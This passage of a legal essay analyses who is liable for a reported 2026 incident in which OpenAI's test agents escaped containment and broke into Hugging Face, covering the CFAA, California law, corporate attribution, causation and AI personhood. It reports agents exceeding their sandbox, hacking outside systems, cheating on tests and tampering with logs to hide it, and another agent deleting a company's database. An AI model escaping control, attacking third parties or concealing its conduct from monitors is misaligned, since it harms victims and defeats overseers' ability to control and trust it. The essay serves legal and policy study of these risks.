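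LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code to counter the argument that the agents did the hacking. The section, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system "autonomously caused the harm". LASST would still have to prove what OpenAI knew. The section also may not apply, because it concerns AI alleged to have harmed the plaintiff, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST.

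Section 502 gives the right to sue to the computer's owner or lessee, so LASST brought its claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices. A private claimant under that law must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, provided that the group had not spent the time preparing its lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that LASST exists to brief people about AI incidents.

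LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action. LASST is asking for a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. Even if LASST won, OpenAI could respond to a later escape by saying that it had not known about the access.

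OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the incident serious but the suit "completely without merit". No ruling on that dispute was publicly known by early December.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a separate suit on 16 November that depends less on proving a hacking crime. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He calls the result a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The state also alleges unfair competition and wants civil penalties (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026). Bonta is accusing OpenAI of knowing that the models were dangerous, and OpenAI's own records of the earlier escapes could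 help to prove this. Pusateri replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

### Ohm's substitution

The best-known argument for treating the intrusion as a crime is Paul Ohm's remark that the incident reports would read like an indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". Ohm told the Senate subcommittee on 30 September that such a document would even contain "the defendant's own confession of guilt".

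Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing that about 700 of some 10,000 agents had taken part in compromising Hugging Face. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Painter also said that agents spent days hiding their cheating on the tests, including by trying to interfere with logs. One agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If an employee had written that, carried on and then tampered with the logs, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of both intention and knowledge.

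But no employee had those thoughts, and Ohm acknowledged, according to Liu, that autonomous systems raise hard questions for criminal statutes that traditionally depend on human intent. Ohm saw more promise in state claims for negligence and defective products, and in laws against unfair or deceptive practices, but expected "a lot of confusing case law" without new legislation.

Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability for the gravest harms, where AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. That would remove the need to prove intent in those cases. It would cover the July intrusion only if lawmakers counted a company like Hugging Face as critical infrastructure.

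### Former prosecutors and the FBI

Leonard Bailey, who headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Kiran Raj, a former senior official at the department, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies were trying to hack anyone. He thought that even if an agent did something intentionally, a prosecutor would find it hard to attribute that intention to the company.

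Michael Zweiback, the former prosecutor who thinks the department has statutes for reckless testing, is more open to a prosecution. He told Tucker that if an agent gets loose and does substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. That is a sensible account of how prosecutors choose cases, but Zweiback named no provision that would punish recklessness alone. Under the CFAA, the department would still need proof that someone intended the break-in or the damage. Bailey and Raj have the stronger argument on the present wording and the known facts. An internal message showing that someone expected the agents to enter outside systems, and was content to let them, would change that assessment.

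FBI director Kash Patel distinguished people who build models to commit crimes, whom he wants the bureau to pursue, from people who "created something lawfully" that a criminal then took and altered. The July case fits neither description, because OpenAI built its models lawfully and they broke into Hugging Face without a criminal altering them. Patel's remarks suggest that such a case would be a low priority but leave open whether it could be a crime.

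Todd Blanche, the attorney general, was less specific, promising to investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". The White House has also cited the CFAA in an executive order that directs prosecutors to pursue people who *use* AI to access computers illegally. That order applies easily to a thief who sends an agent into a bank's network, but less easily to a company whose agent goes there on its own.

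### Whether wilful blindness could supply the missing knowledge

When people avoid learning a fact because they suspect it would incriminate them, courts call this wilful blindness and treat it as knowledge. In a leading American case from 1976, a stranger in Tijuana offered Charles Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. Jewell noticed a hidden compartment but did not look inside. It held 110 pounds of marijuana, and a federal appeals court upheld his conviction for knowingly importing and possessing the drug.

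The Supreme Court set a strict test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the doctrine from criminal law. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness is not enough, so a driver who merely knows that smugglers sometimes hide drugs in cars is not wilfully blind.

In the July case, the relevant fact is that agents were entering other people's computers without permission. The alert of 27 June might have led staff to suspect this, especially since they knew agents had reached the internet in May. But staff did not refuse to look. They traced the alert to a particular test run, although they then let the run continue. They also took the compromised service offline on 5 July and repaired it before restarting the tests. If they believed the repairs had contained the agents, they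 did not think an outside break-in highly probable.

LASST's better evidence is that OpenAI ran these tests without the monitors it already used on many training runs. If staff left the monitors off to save money, or never thought about using them, they may have been reckless or negligent. A court could well find wilful blindness if a manager had written, "Keep the monitors off these runs, because we don't want a record of where the agents go," but no such message has come to light.

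Timing is another difficulty. The Hugging Face intrusion had not happened when OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, so no one could have ignored it then. LASST would have a stronger case with evidence from 11–13 July, for example that an engineer saw traffic to Hugging Face and closed the alert without opening it. Evidence that agents had entered other outside systems before the restart would also help.

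Even strong evidence of wilful blindness would help more in California than in federal court, because wilful blindness can substitute for the knowledge that section 502 requires. A CFAA prosecutor must also show that someone *intended* the access, and a person can strongly suspect that access is happening without intending it. After the disclosures of 2026, companies will find it harder to say that they never suspected such access, but a general awareness that agents sometimes escape is still closer to recklessness than to wilful blindness about a particular break-in.

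### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed changing the mental element. Their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October, would make developers and operators (roughly, deployers) of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

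A Chinese-language summary by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out the main terms. The bill would amend the CFAA as follows:

- **Developers** would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against it.
- **Operators** would be liable for hacking damage or loss under a standard that combines knowledge with recklessness.
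- **The US attorney general and state attorneys general** could bring cases against operators and developers, including for conspiracy and attempt.

For developers, this is a negligence standard. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models could hack, since ExploitGym existed to measure that ability. A trial would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and prosecutors could use the alerts of May and June as evidence.

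The standard for operators is less clear. As 葉 describes it, an operator is liable for knowing that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss. If the operator must know that the agent will do damage, the bill would add little for a case like July's. If an operator who knowingly runs an agent is liable for recklessly causing damage, the bill would fill the gap in the CFAA. Which reading is right could decide whether a company that buys an agent, ignores two warnings and leaves it running has committed a crime.

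Hawley summed up the principle at the hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it". That describes strict liability, but the bill's provision for developers is milder, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable. The bill is also harsher than Hawley's slogan in one way, since Murphy said that executives could go to prison. It is unlikely to pass, because Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

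The main objection to lowering the mental element is that it would turn honest accidents into crimes. Suppose a hospital hires a small security firm to test its network with an AI agent, and the agent finds a password that also opens a supplier's server and uses it to get in. The firm has a good defence under the present CFAA, because it meant no harm and had permission for everything it intended. If negligence were enough, its liability would depend on how a jury judged its safeguards after the break-in had made the danger look obvious. Some researchers would give up such work, and companies might run fewer tests of dangerous abilities or keep quiet about what went wrong. Security researchers have reason to be wary, since many in their field have long criticised the CFAA as too broad.

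Supporters can reply that a reasonable-safeguards test already protects careful deployers. The security firm could show that it had limited the agent to the hospital's addresses, watched the run and stopped it promptly. Congress could also write the Justice Department's protection for good-faith research into the statute, so that researchers need not rely on a policy that the department can withdraw. The existing rule also discourages close monitoring, because a company that monitors its agents may acquire the knowledge that makes it guilty, which it would not have if it had carelessly failed to check.

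The reply is convincing for civil liability, where carelessness is a familiar ground for damages. It is weaker as a justification for prison, because ordinary negligence can consist of a single oversight by someone who never noticed the risk. Recklessness would be a better threshold there. The security firm that overlooked a shared password would not be criminally punished, but a manager who read a warning that agents were escaping and restarted them without a good reason could be.

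Bailey told Johnson that a special rule for AI agents might not help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be "technology neutral". Congress could meet that concern by making it a crime to recklessly cause unauthorised access by *any* automated means. That rule would apply to both an AI agent and a self-copying worm whose author had meant it to stay in the laboratory.

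## Whether a machine's conduct can be treated as the company's own

A company can be guilty of a crime that its directors never wanted, because the law sometimes counts an employee's act and state of mind as the company's own. If the same rules covered AI agents, a prosecutor in the July case would not have to find anyone at OpenAI who intended the break-in, because the agents' plan might be enough. But courts developed these rules for human wrongdoers, and each rule requires something that software lacks.

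### The employer's liability for an employee's wrong

To establish vicarious liability, a claimant has to show that an employee, or someone in a similar position, committed a civil wrong in the course of the job. The employer's own care makes no difference. If a supermarket's delivery driver hits a cyclist while texting, the supermarket has to pay even if it trained him well and banned phones. The supermarket is generally not liable if he worked for an independent courier firm. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that American courts distinguish employees from contractors by looking at the contract and how much control the company exercised.

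Acts motivated by a private grudge usually fall outside the course of employment. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for the actions of an internal auditor who had put nearly 100,000 colleagues' payroll details online. He had access to the data through his work, but he was pursuing a vendetta against his employer.

An AI agent would usually meet this condition. The July agents were working on a task OpenAI had set, and they had no private life that could give rise to a grudge. Gervais and Nay add in *The Phantom Agent* that a broad instruction would widen the scope of an AI agent's work, just as a broad job description does for an employee.

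The claim fails on the other two conditions. Software owes no legal duties, so it cannot commit a civil wrong for which an employer could be liable. It is also not an employee, or an agent in the legal sense, which means someone who has agreed to act on another's behalf and under their control. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that such an agreement needs two legal persons.

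Lawmakers could remove these obstacles. Mukherjee and Chang note that slaves in Rome were not legal persons, yet a master was liable for a slave's business dealings. He was liable in full if he had ordered the deal, and otherwise up to the value of the fund he had let the slave manage. A statute could make deployers liable for software in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a slave was a human being, and a Roman judge could still ask whether the slave had meant to cheat.

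Victims may not need vicarious liability. Gabison and Xian also describe claims for negligent selection and negligent supervision, which concern the company's own carelessness in choosing or watching whoever did the work.

### Corporate crime in the United States

In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railroad whose assistant traffic manager had arranged illegal rebates for sugar shippers. Under the rule federal courts developed from that case, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and intends, at least in part, to benefit the company, even if the company does not profit.

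Instructions to obey the law are not a defence. A federal appeals court upheld an antitrust conviction of Hilton Hotels in 1972, even though managers said they had told the purchasing agent at its Portland hotel not to join a boycott of suppliers. If this rule covered AI agents, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying it had told its agents to attack only the test's targets.

But the rule applies only when an employee is guilty of the whole crime, including its mental element. The law attributes that employee's intention to the company, and an AI agent has no intention that criminal law recognises. This is why the result changes so much when Ohm replaces "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

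Intent to benefit the company is also missing, though Mukherjee and Chang suggest a substitute. They compare the objective that staff build into a system, such as raising revenue, to an employee's aim of helping the firm. The comparison works for a pricing program that keeps rents high by using competitors' private data. It is much weaker in the July case, because stolen answers spoil the measurement OpenAI ran the test to get.

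### The British rule on senior managers

For decades, British prosecutors found it very hard to convict large companies of offences that require a mental element. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a shop charged more for washing powder than its poster advertised because the manager failed to check the stock. The House of Lords held that a shop manager was not Tesco's "directing mind and will", so his failure could not be treated as the company's own. Willkie's *Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that prosecutors typically had to show that the board, or a committee with its authority, was involved.

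Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes in December 2023. A second change extended this to all offences, including computer misuse, and took effect on 29 June 2026, nine days before OpenAI's agents escaped. Under section 250, if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organisation commits it too. A senior manager is an individual who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to run them. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, notes that the test is a person's real influence rather than their job title.

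Section 250 is in some ways harsher than the American rule. Prosecutors don't have to show that the manager meant to benefit the company, and the company can't defend itself by showing that its procedures were good. According to an article on Mondaq, prosecutors also don't have to show that the organisation knew of the conduct, only that it was the type of action the manager could normally take.

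An AI agent cannot be a senior manager, because the Act defines a senior manager as an "individual". This restriction will matter more as companies automate management. Suppose a delivery firm lets an AI system run its whole British network, and the system breaks into a rival's booking computer. The system was doing a senior manager's work, but section 250 makes it easier to convict the company only if a human manager is guilty. A prosecutor would still have to show that such a manager committed the computer offence, with the knowledge it requires. If the system replaced the person who used to run the network, there may be no such manager.

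### Adding up what employees knew

American prosecutors can sometimes prove that a company knew something without showing that any one employee knew all of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on over thirty visits, each time by presenting several cheques for smaller sums. The bank had not reported these withdrawals, although the law required it to. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew. The appeals court agreed, reasoning that corporations divide knowledge into compartments.

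This doctrine of collective knowledge is disputed. In a 2010 civil case about a government contractor, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let a jury find guilty knowledge by combining facts that different employees knew innocently. English courts have generally refused to combine employees' states of mind at all.

Even the generous version of the doctrine would not be enough in the July case. Together, OpenAI's staff may have understood the danger better than any one of them did, but there is no evidence that any of them knew during the break-in where the agents were. That information was only in the agents' unread logs, and the doctrine combines only what employees know. Even if a court did count the logs, it would attribute only knowledge to OpenAI, not intention.

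### A trading program in Singapore and a hiring program in California

Singapore's highest court had to decide what a program's owner knew in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it failed to update part of its system, which left the exchange short of orders. B2C2's trading program had no market price to go by, so it used a preset one and sold ether for about 250 times its market value. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a fundamental mistake that B2C2 knew about.

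Nobody at B2C2 had been watching the trades, so the majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Maxime Boonen. It did so because the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The majority asked whether Boonen had written the program knowing that a trade at the preset price could happen only through someone's mistake, and intending to profit from it. It found that he had not, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

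The majority's reasoning does not apply well to AI agents. Nobody wrote code that sent the July agents to Hugging Face. A court that looked only at what the developers knew when they trained the models or started the test would find that they did not know about the break-in, and the less predictable a company's agents were, the less the company would know. Mance's approach avoids this result, but it is a way to undo an unfair bargain, and in a criminal case it would come close to replacing a requirement of knowledge with one of negligence.

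*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, concerns whether a company that sells software can be its customers' agent, not whether the software itself can be. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software without success, and sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only sold software and was not the employer. In July 2024 the judge let part of the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had plausibly handed it the traditional job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other older applicants to join the age claim.

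However, the agent in that ruling is Workday, a company that can make contracts and pay damages, rather than its software. The surviving claims also concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice unjustifiably disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid discrimination law by handing a decision to a program, but it doesn't show how a court could attribute intent to the program or anyone else.

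### Diamantis on algorithms as part of the corporate mind

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argued in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that the law should sometimes treat companies as knowing what is stored on their servers and intending what their automated systems decide. He drew on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who had argued that if a man with Alzheimer's disease writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memory, the notebook is part of his mind. Diamantis argued that a program that approves a bank's loans can likewise be part of the bank's mind.

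The argument applies better to a lending program than to an escaped agent. Otto trusts his notebook and acts on what he reads in it, and a bank likewise adopts its program's decisions by paying out the loans. OpenAI's staff had not read the agents' plan to enter Hugging Face, let alone adopted it, so the plan is more like a page in Otto's notebook that someone else wrote and he never read.

Diamantis made a simpler proposal in *Employed Algorithms* (2023). A company that has substantial control over an algorithm and gains substantial benefits from it should be liable for the algorithm's harms as if the algorithm were a human employee. OpenAI could argue that it lost control when the agents escaped, but it could still switch them off, and an employer doesn't avoid liability just because a driver leaves the planned route.

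### The proposal to treat the deployer as if it had acted

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and proposes that anyone who deploys an AI model should be liable for what it does as if they had done it themselves. Where an offence requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did. The law would therefore treat OpenAI as having hacked Hugging Face. The post argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent harm is fully responsible for it, because that party then has to reduce the harm and cannot just collect paperwork to prove it was careful.

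Under the proposal, the AI's fault would matter but the deployer's would not, so despite the title, this is not liability without fault in the usual sense. The author's test is whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime. This resembles what LawAI, a research institute, calls the Fictive Approach, under which an AI agent breaks a law whenever a human would have broken it by the same act. LawAI notes that this approach cannot work for laws written only for AI. For example, no human could break a statute requiring AI agents to identify themselves as AI, so there would be no human violation to compare with the AI's act.

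The author would look for intent in the model's written reasoning, to see whether it realised that it was hacking. Another participant asked what would happen if the model produced no such reasoning or nobody had kept it. This is a serious problem, because a deployer whose guilt depended on its logs would have a reason to keep fewer of them. A supporter had praised no-fault liability for removing a similar incentive, since companies under a negligence rule may avoid gathering evidence of risks because it could later be used against them. The proposal would bring that incentive back for crimes of intent.

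It also defines the deployer as whoever runs the model, even if someone else decides what the model can access. If Anthropic ran the model that deleted PocketOS's database, it would be liable for the deletion, even though it didn't choose to leave the access token in that file. The author would also hold users liable, but only if they had asked for something illegal.

### A dog's owner, an employer and a banned model

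One critic in the LessWrong discussion said that if his dog bit someone, he should pay for the stitches, but the law should not treat him as having bitten the victim. The author replied that an AI is far more like an employee than like a dog. That is fair as a description of what AI agents can do, but the law usually distinguishes paying for a wrong from committing it, even when the wrongdoer is an employee. A supermarket pays for its driver's carelessness without being treated as careless itself. American corporate criminal law does treat the company as the offender, but only when an employee is guilty. Gervais and Nay similarly note that animals behave purposefully, yet lawmakers have put the risk on their owners without generally attributing intent to the animals. The critic's objection therefore defeats the criminal half of the proposal as an extension of existing law, but does not affect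 the duty to pay.

Another participant doubted that the comparison with employees would lead to many prosecutions. He argued that if a human employee of OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, prosecutors would have been very unlikely to charge the company. State laws often follow the Model Penal Code, which makes a company liable for most serious crimes only if its board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated them. Federal law is broader, but Justice Department guidelines discourage charging a company that has a strong compliance programme for a rogue employee's isolated act.

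The author's side replied that prosecutors would act if the misconduct became a regular pattern. The July intrusion involved 700 agents, and a company could hardly call a burglary by 700 of its staff an isolated act. But the agents were running copies of the same models, so their number may reflect a single flaw repeated many times. A better sign of a pattern is whether managers learned of earlier escapes and let the agents continue, which is again a question about what people did.

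The participants also disagreed about punishment. An employee who hacks a company can go to prison and lose their job, but a model can't. One participant proposed making it illegal to run a convicted model, or close relatives of it, until its developer had retrained it and shown that it was safer. Cloud companies might have to scan their servers for banned models. Others objected that a business could lose its product overnight because someone across the country had given the same model a strange prompt, and that the rule would amount to a ban on AI models because any model could be made to do something illegal. The rule's supporter replied that courts could be lenient when someone had worked hard to trick a model.

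Banning an unsafe model may be a good idea, and regulators can do it without finding the model guilty of anything, just as they recall cars with faulty brakes. Gervais and Nay add that AI agents can change into other versions of themselves, which would make a later punishment ineffective.

The remaining punishment would fall on the deployer, usually as a fine, so one participant asked why civil liability would not be enough. The author wanted fines to push companies to invest in safeguards, and conceded that individuals who run their own models should be treated more leniently because they could go to prison. The best case for criminal fines is that a prosecutor can act when victims don't sue, and Hugging Face had not sued. But a regulator could also impose fines without pretending that the company had committed the hack.

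### Attribution without a guilty machine

Gervais and Nay want courts to treat AI conduct as intentional in some areas of law but not in others. They argue that legal intent has always been a way to allocate responsibility, and that courts infer it from behaviour without looking into anyone's mind. They propose five factors:

- **Autonomy:** how far the system chose its own methods without human control.
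- **Persistence:** whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles.
- **Reliance:** whether its designers made it likely that people would trust it.
- **Opacity:** how hard it is to explain what it did.
- **Context:** whether someone deployed it in a high-risk area, such as healthcare, or among vulnerable people.

Researchers tested an AI agent's persistence by telling it to build a small web service while they introduced faults such as missing components and blocked files. In fifty trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. These obstacles were technical faults rather than prohibitions, so the July records are better evidence of what agents may do when a goal conflicts with a rule.

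Autonomy and persistence are evidence of purpose, and the July agents had plenty of both. The other three factors are mainly reasons to make someone responsible. A system's conduct is no more intentional when nobody can explain it or when its user is a child. Gervais and Nay could accept this, since they regard intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, but in that case a judge might as well ask directly who should bear the loss.

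They reject the shortcut for criminal law because punishment presupposes someone it makes sense to blame, and they think AI systems do not qualify. They would instead use evidence of persistence against the people who deploy the systems. As it becomes better known that agents work around obstacles, deployers will find it harder to deny that they were aware of the risk, which strengthens the case for recklessness. This would help a prosecutor only where recklessness is enough for the offence.

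Mukherjee and Chang also want to use the machine's behaviour as evidence about people. Under their idea of "operational agency", the goal people built into a system is evidence of what they intended, its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of how careful they were. A court would then draw a graph linking the developer, deployer, user and AI systems, and use the evidence to divide fault among the people and companies. For example, a reward for imitating a competitor's packaging would suggest that the developer meant to infringe, while a goal of maximising engagement "at all costs" might suggest recklessness or negligence. If the harm was unforeseeable and the safeguards were sound, nobody would be at fault.

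In the July case, the goal that OpenAI set would prove only an intention to hack the test's own targets. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer cannot call a harm unforeseeable if the system's own logs contained a prediction of it. Logs from before OpenAI restarted the test could show what the company should have known by then. A log that an agent wrote during the break-in could only help to show that somebody should have been reading the logs and should have stopped the run. Operational agency is therefore much more useful for proving carelessness than for proving a crime of intent.

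### Legal personhood for AI

If the law won't hold a company responsible for its AI as it does for an employee, it could hold the AI itself responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Commission did not take up the idea. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. In early summer 2026, according to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that such an agent has no money to lose and can't be jailed because it has no body.

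Companies have no bodies either, so Harari's objection needs more support. Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, provides that support in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. For two thousand years, the law has recognised persons that are not human, including corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and rivers. Each has acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent, by contrast, can act by itself but may have no human in the responsible position.

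*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) similarly describes the legal person associated with a river as an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, rather than the water itself. The paper also explains why old cases such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) are no precedent for blaming objects. The court was deciding who should have the wine, and naming the casks let its ruling bind owners who were absent or unknown.

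Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is not sufficient. It would give claimants a defendant to name, but no representative to appear in court, no assets to pay damages and no way to stop the agent. Joanna Bryson, Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that it could also do harm, because people could use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability. A company might put its riskiest agent into a separate legal person with no money and leave victims to sue that person. Compulsory insurance would reduce the danger, but lawmakers could require deployers to insure their agents without making the agents persons.

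Rajagopalan thinks personhood is not necessary either, because what matters is whether the authorities can find someone to hold responsible. One firm may build and deploy the agent, as OpenAI did in July. The developer and the deployer may be separate but known, as in the PocketOS case. Or both may be unidentifiable, as with an agent that runs on a rented server and pays its bills in cryptocurrency. She tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability, and finds that all five fail when the developer and deployer are unknown, because there is nobody to sue, and making the agent a person would not reveal who launched it.

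She would instead borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and road haulage. Her scheme combines registration, identification, verification, proof of ability to pay, records covering an agent's whole life, and the power to suspend it. But an AI agent is easier to hide than an unregistered aircraft, because it needs only a server and a way to pay for it. The scheme would therefore probably depend on cloud and payment companies refusing to serve unregistered agents.

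## Whether the machine's choice or a supervisor's lapse breaks the link to the deployer

Someone who sues a deployer for its own carelessness must show that the carelessness caused the harm, but does not have to attribute the agent's conduct to the deployer. The deployer can reply that something else came between its carelessness and the harm, such as a decision the agent made for itself or the lapse of a supervisor who was supposed to be watching.

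### Factual cause and legal cause

Carelessness is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In a 1969 English case, three night watchmen fell ill after drinking tea, and the doctor on duty at a hospital sent them away without examining them. One of them died of arsenic poisoning. His widow lost her claim against the hospital because he would have died even with prompt treatment.

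In the July case, whether a lapse caused the break-in depends on which lapse the claimant chooses. Restarting the tests on 7 July was plainly a factual cause. It is harder to show that the missing monitors were one. A claimant would have to show that they would have raised an alert in time and that somebody would have acted on it, and staff had let a run continue after the alert of 27 June. But OpenAI could not safely argue that it would have ignored another alert too, because the House of Lords accepted in *Bolitho* (1997) that a defendant cannot escape liability by saying that it would have made a second careless mistake anyway.

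The carelessness must also be a legal cause of the harm, which American lawyers call a proximate cause. This requirement excludes coincidences. If a tree falls on a car that was under it only because the driver had been speeding, courts don't hold the driver responsible for the passenger's injuries.

Intervening acts are the main source of argument about legal cause. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré drew from the cases the principle that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally ends the first person's responsibility for what follows. The House of Lords applied this principle in *R v Kennedy* (2007). A dealer had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to an adult, who injected himself and died. The Lords quashed the dealer's conviction for manslaughter because the man had made his own choice.

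A choice made under pressure does not break the link between the first person's act and the harm. In 1773 an English court held a man liable for throwing a lit firework into a crowded market, where it put out the claimant's eye. He was liable even though two other people had each thrown the firework on, to protect themselves or the goods on the stalls, before it injured the claimant.

A defendant also can't escape liability by pointing to another person's free choice if the defendant's fault was failing to guard against that choice. In a 1948 case, a decorator left a customer's front door unlocked and had to pay for the jewellery a thief then took. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), boys from a youth detention centre slipped away at night while the three officers in charge of them were in bed, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the government could be liable, even though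 the boys had freely chosen to take a boat. American courts follow a similar rule.

The behaviour of an animal or a mechanism usually doesn't break the link to the deployer. In a 1935 English case, a driver left two horses unattended in a busy street. A boy threw a stone, the horses bolted, and a policeman was hurt stopping them. The court held the driver's employer liable and did not treat the horses' bolting as breaking the link between the driver's conduct and the injury.

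### Which side an AI agent's choice falls on

The July agents' conduct looks more like the boys' than the horses'. They worked out a plan over several days, and the one that doubted whether the attack was authorised could have declined to join, as others did. On the agent view, their conduct was close to a deliberate and informed choice.

But the reasons for letting a person's choice break the link to an earlier actor do not extend to AI agents. One reason is that the second person can be made to pay or go to prison, as the thief in the decorator's case could have been if the police had caught him. Another is respect for adults, who may decide for themselves what risks to run, as the heroin user did. An AI agent has no money and no life of its own to risk. Courts also hold that many human choices do not break the link. In *R v Michael*, the five-year-old who gave the baby laudanum did not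 break the link to the mother. Alexander and colleagues note that the law treats AI systems much as it treats dogs, as objects that can do harm but cannot be responsible for it.

A court could accept the agent view in full and still reject the defence in the July case. OpenAI had built an enclosure to keep the agents in, and knew from May that they could get out. Such an enclosure is meant to prevent an escape followed by a break-in, so OpenAI would be in the same position as the officers who went to bed. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes California's complaint against the company, which calls the attacks a "predictable result" of OpenAI's internal culture. The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number would help a claimant most if many of the episodes came before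 July.

Jurors may be more willing than judges to treat the machine as the cause. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role in the losses at 80 on average and the user's at 42. They also blamed the AI more than the user. In a second experiment, with about 160 people, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, 82 to 62, when the user had told the AI to hack. It made no significant difference whether the AI had chosen only the means or the goal as well.

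These results are less helpful to a company than they look. Participants scored each party separately, so a high score for the AI did not lower anyone else's. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants rated the developer as highly causal too, and lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI. An ordinary user who set a harmless goal could take some comfort from this, but in July OpenAI was the developer and had set hacking as the goal.

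### California's AB 316

California legislated on this point in AB 316, a bill by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell. It added the Civil Code section that LASST relies on in its suit against OpenAI. GovBuddy's *AB 316* reproduces the text, which has three subsections.

Subsection (a) defines artificial intelligence broadly, as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that influence physical or virtual surroundings. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a May analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the definition as covering systems from search engines to the most advanced models. A welding robot that repeats a stored movement probably falls outside the definition, because it infers nothing.

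Under subsection (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that the plaintiff says caused the harm may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This applies to developers, deployers, users, and firms that adapt someone else's model. The section concerns civil actions, so a prosecutor cannot rely on it.

Subsection (c) preserves every other affirmative defence, along with evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Under comparative fault, a jury divides the blame in percentages, so a victim found 20% at fault loses 20% of the damages. A defendant might argue that the AI agent is an "entity" that can share the blame, but accepting that argument would bring back the defence that subsection (b) removes.

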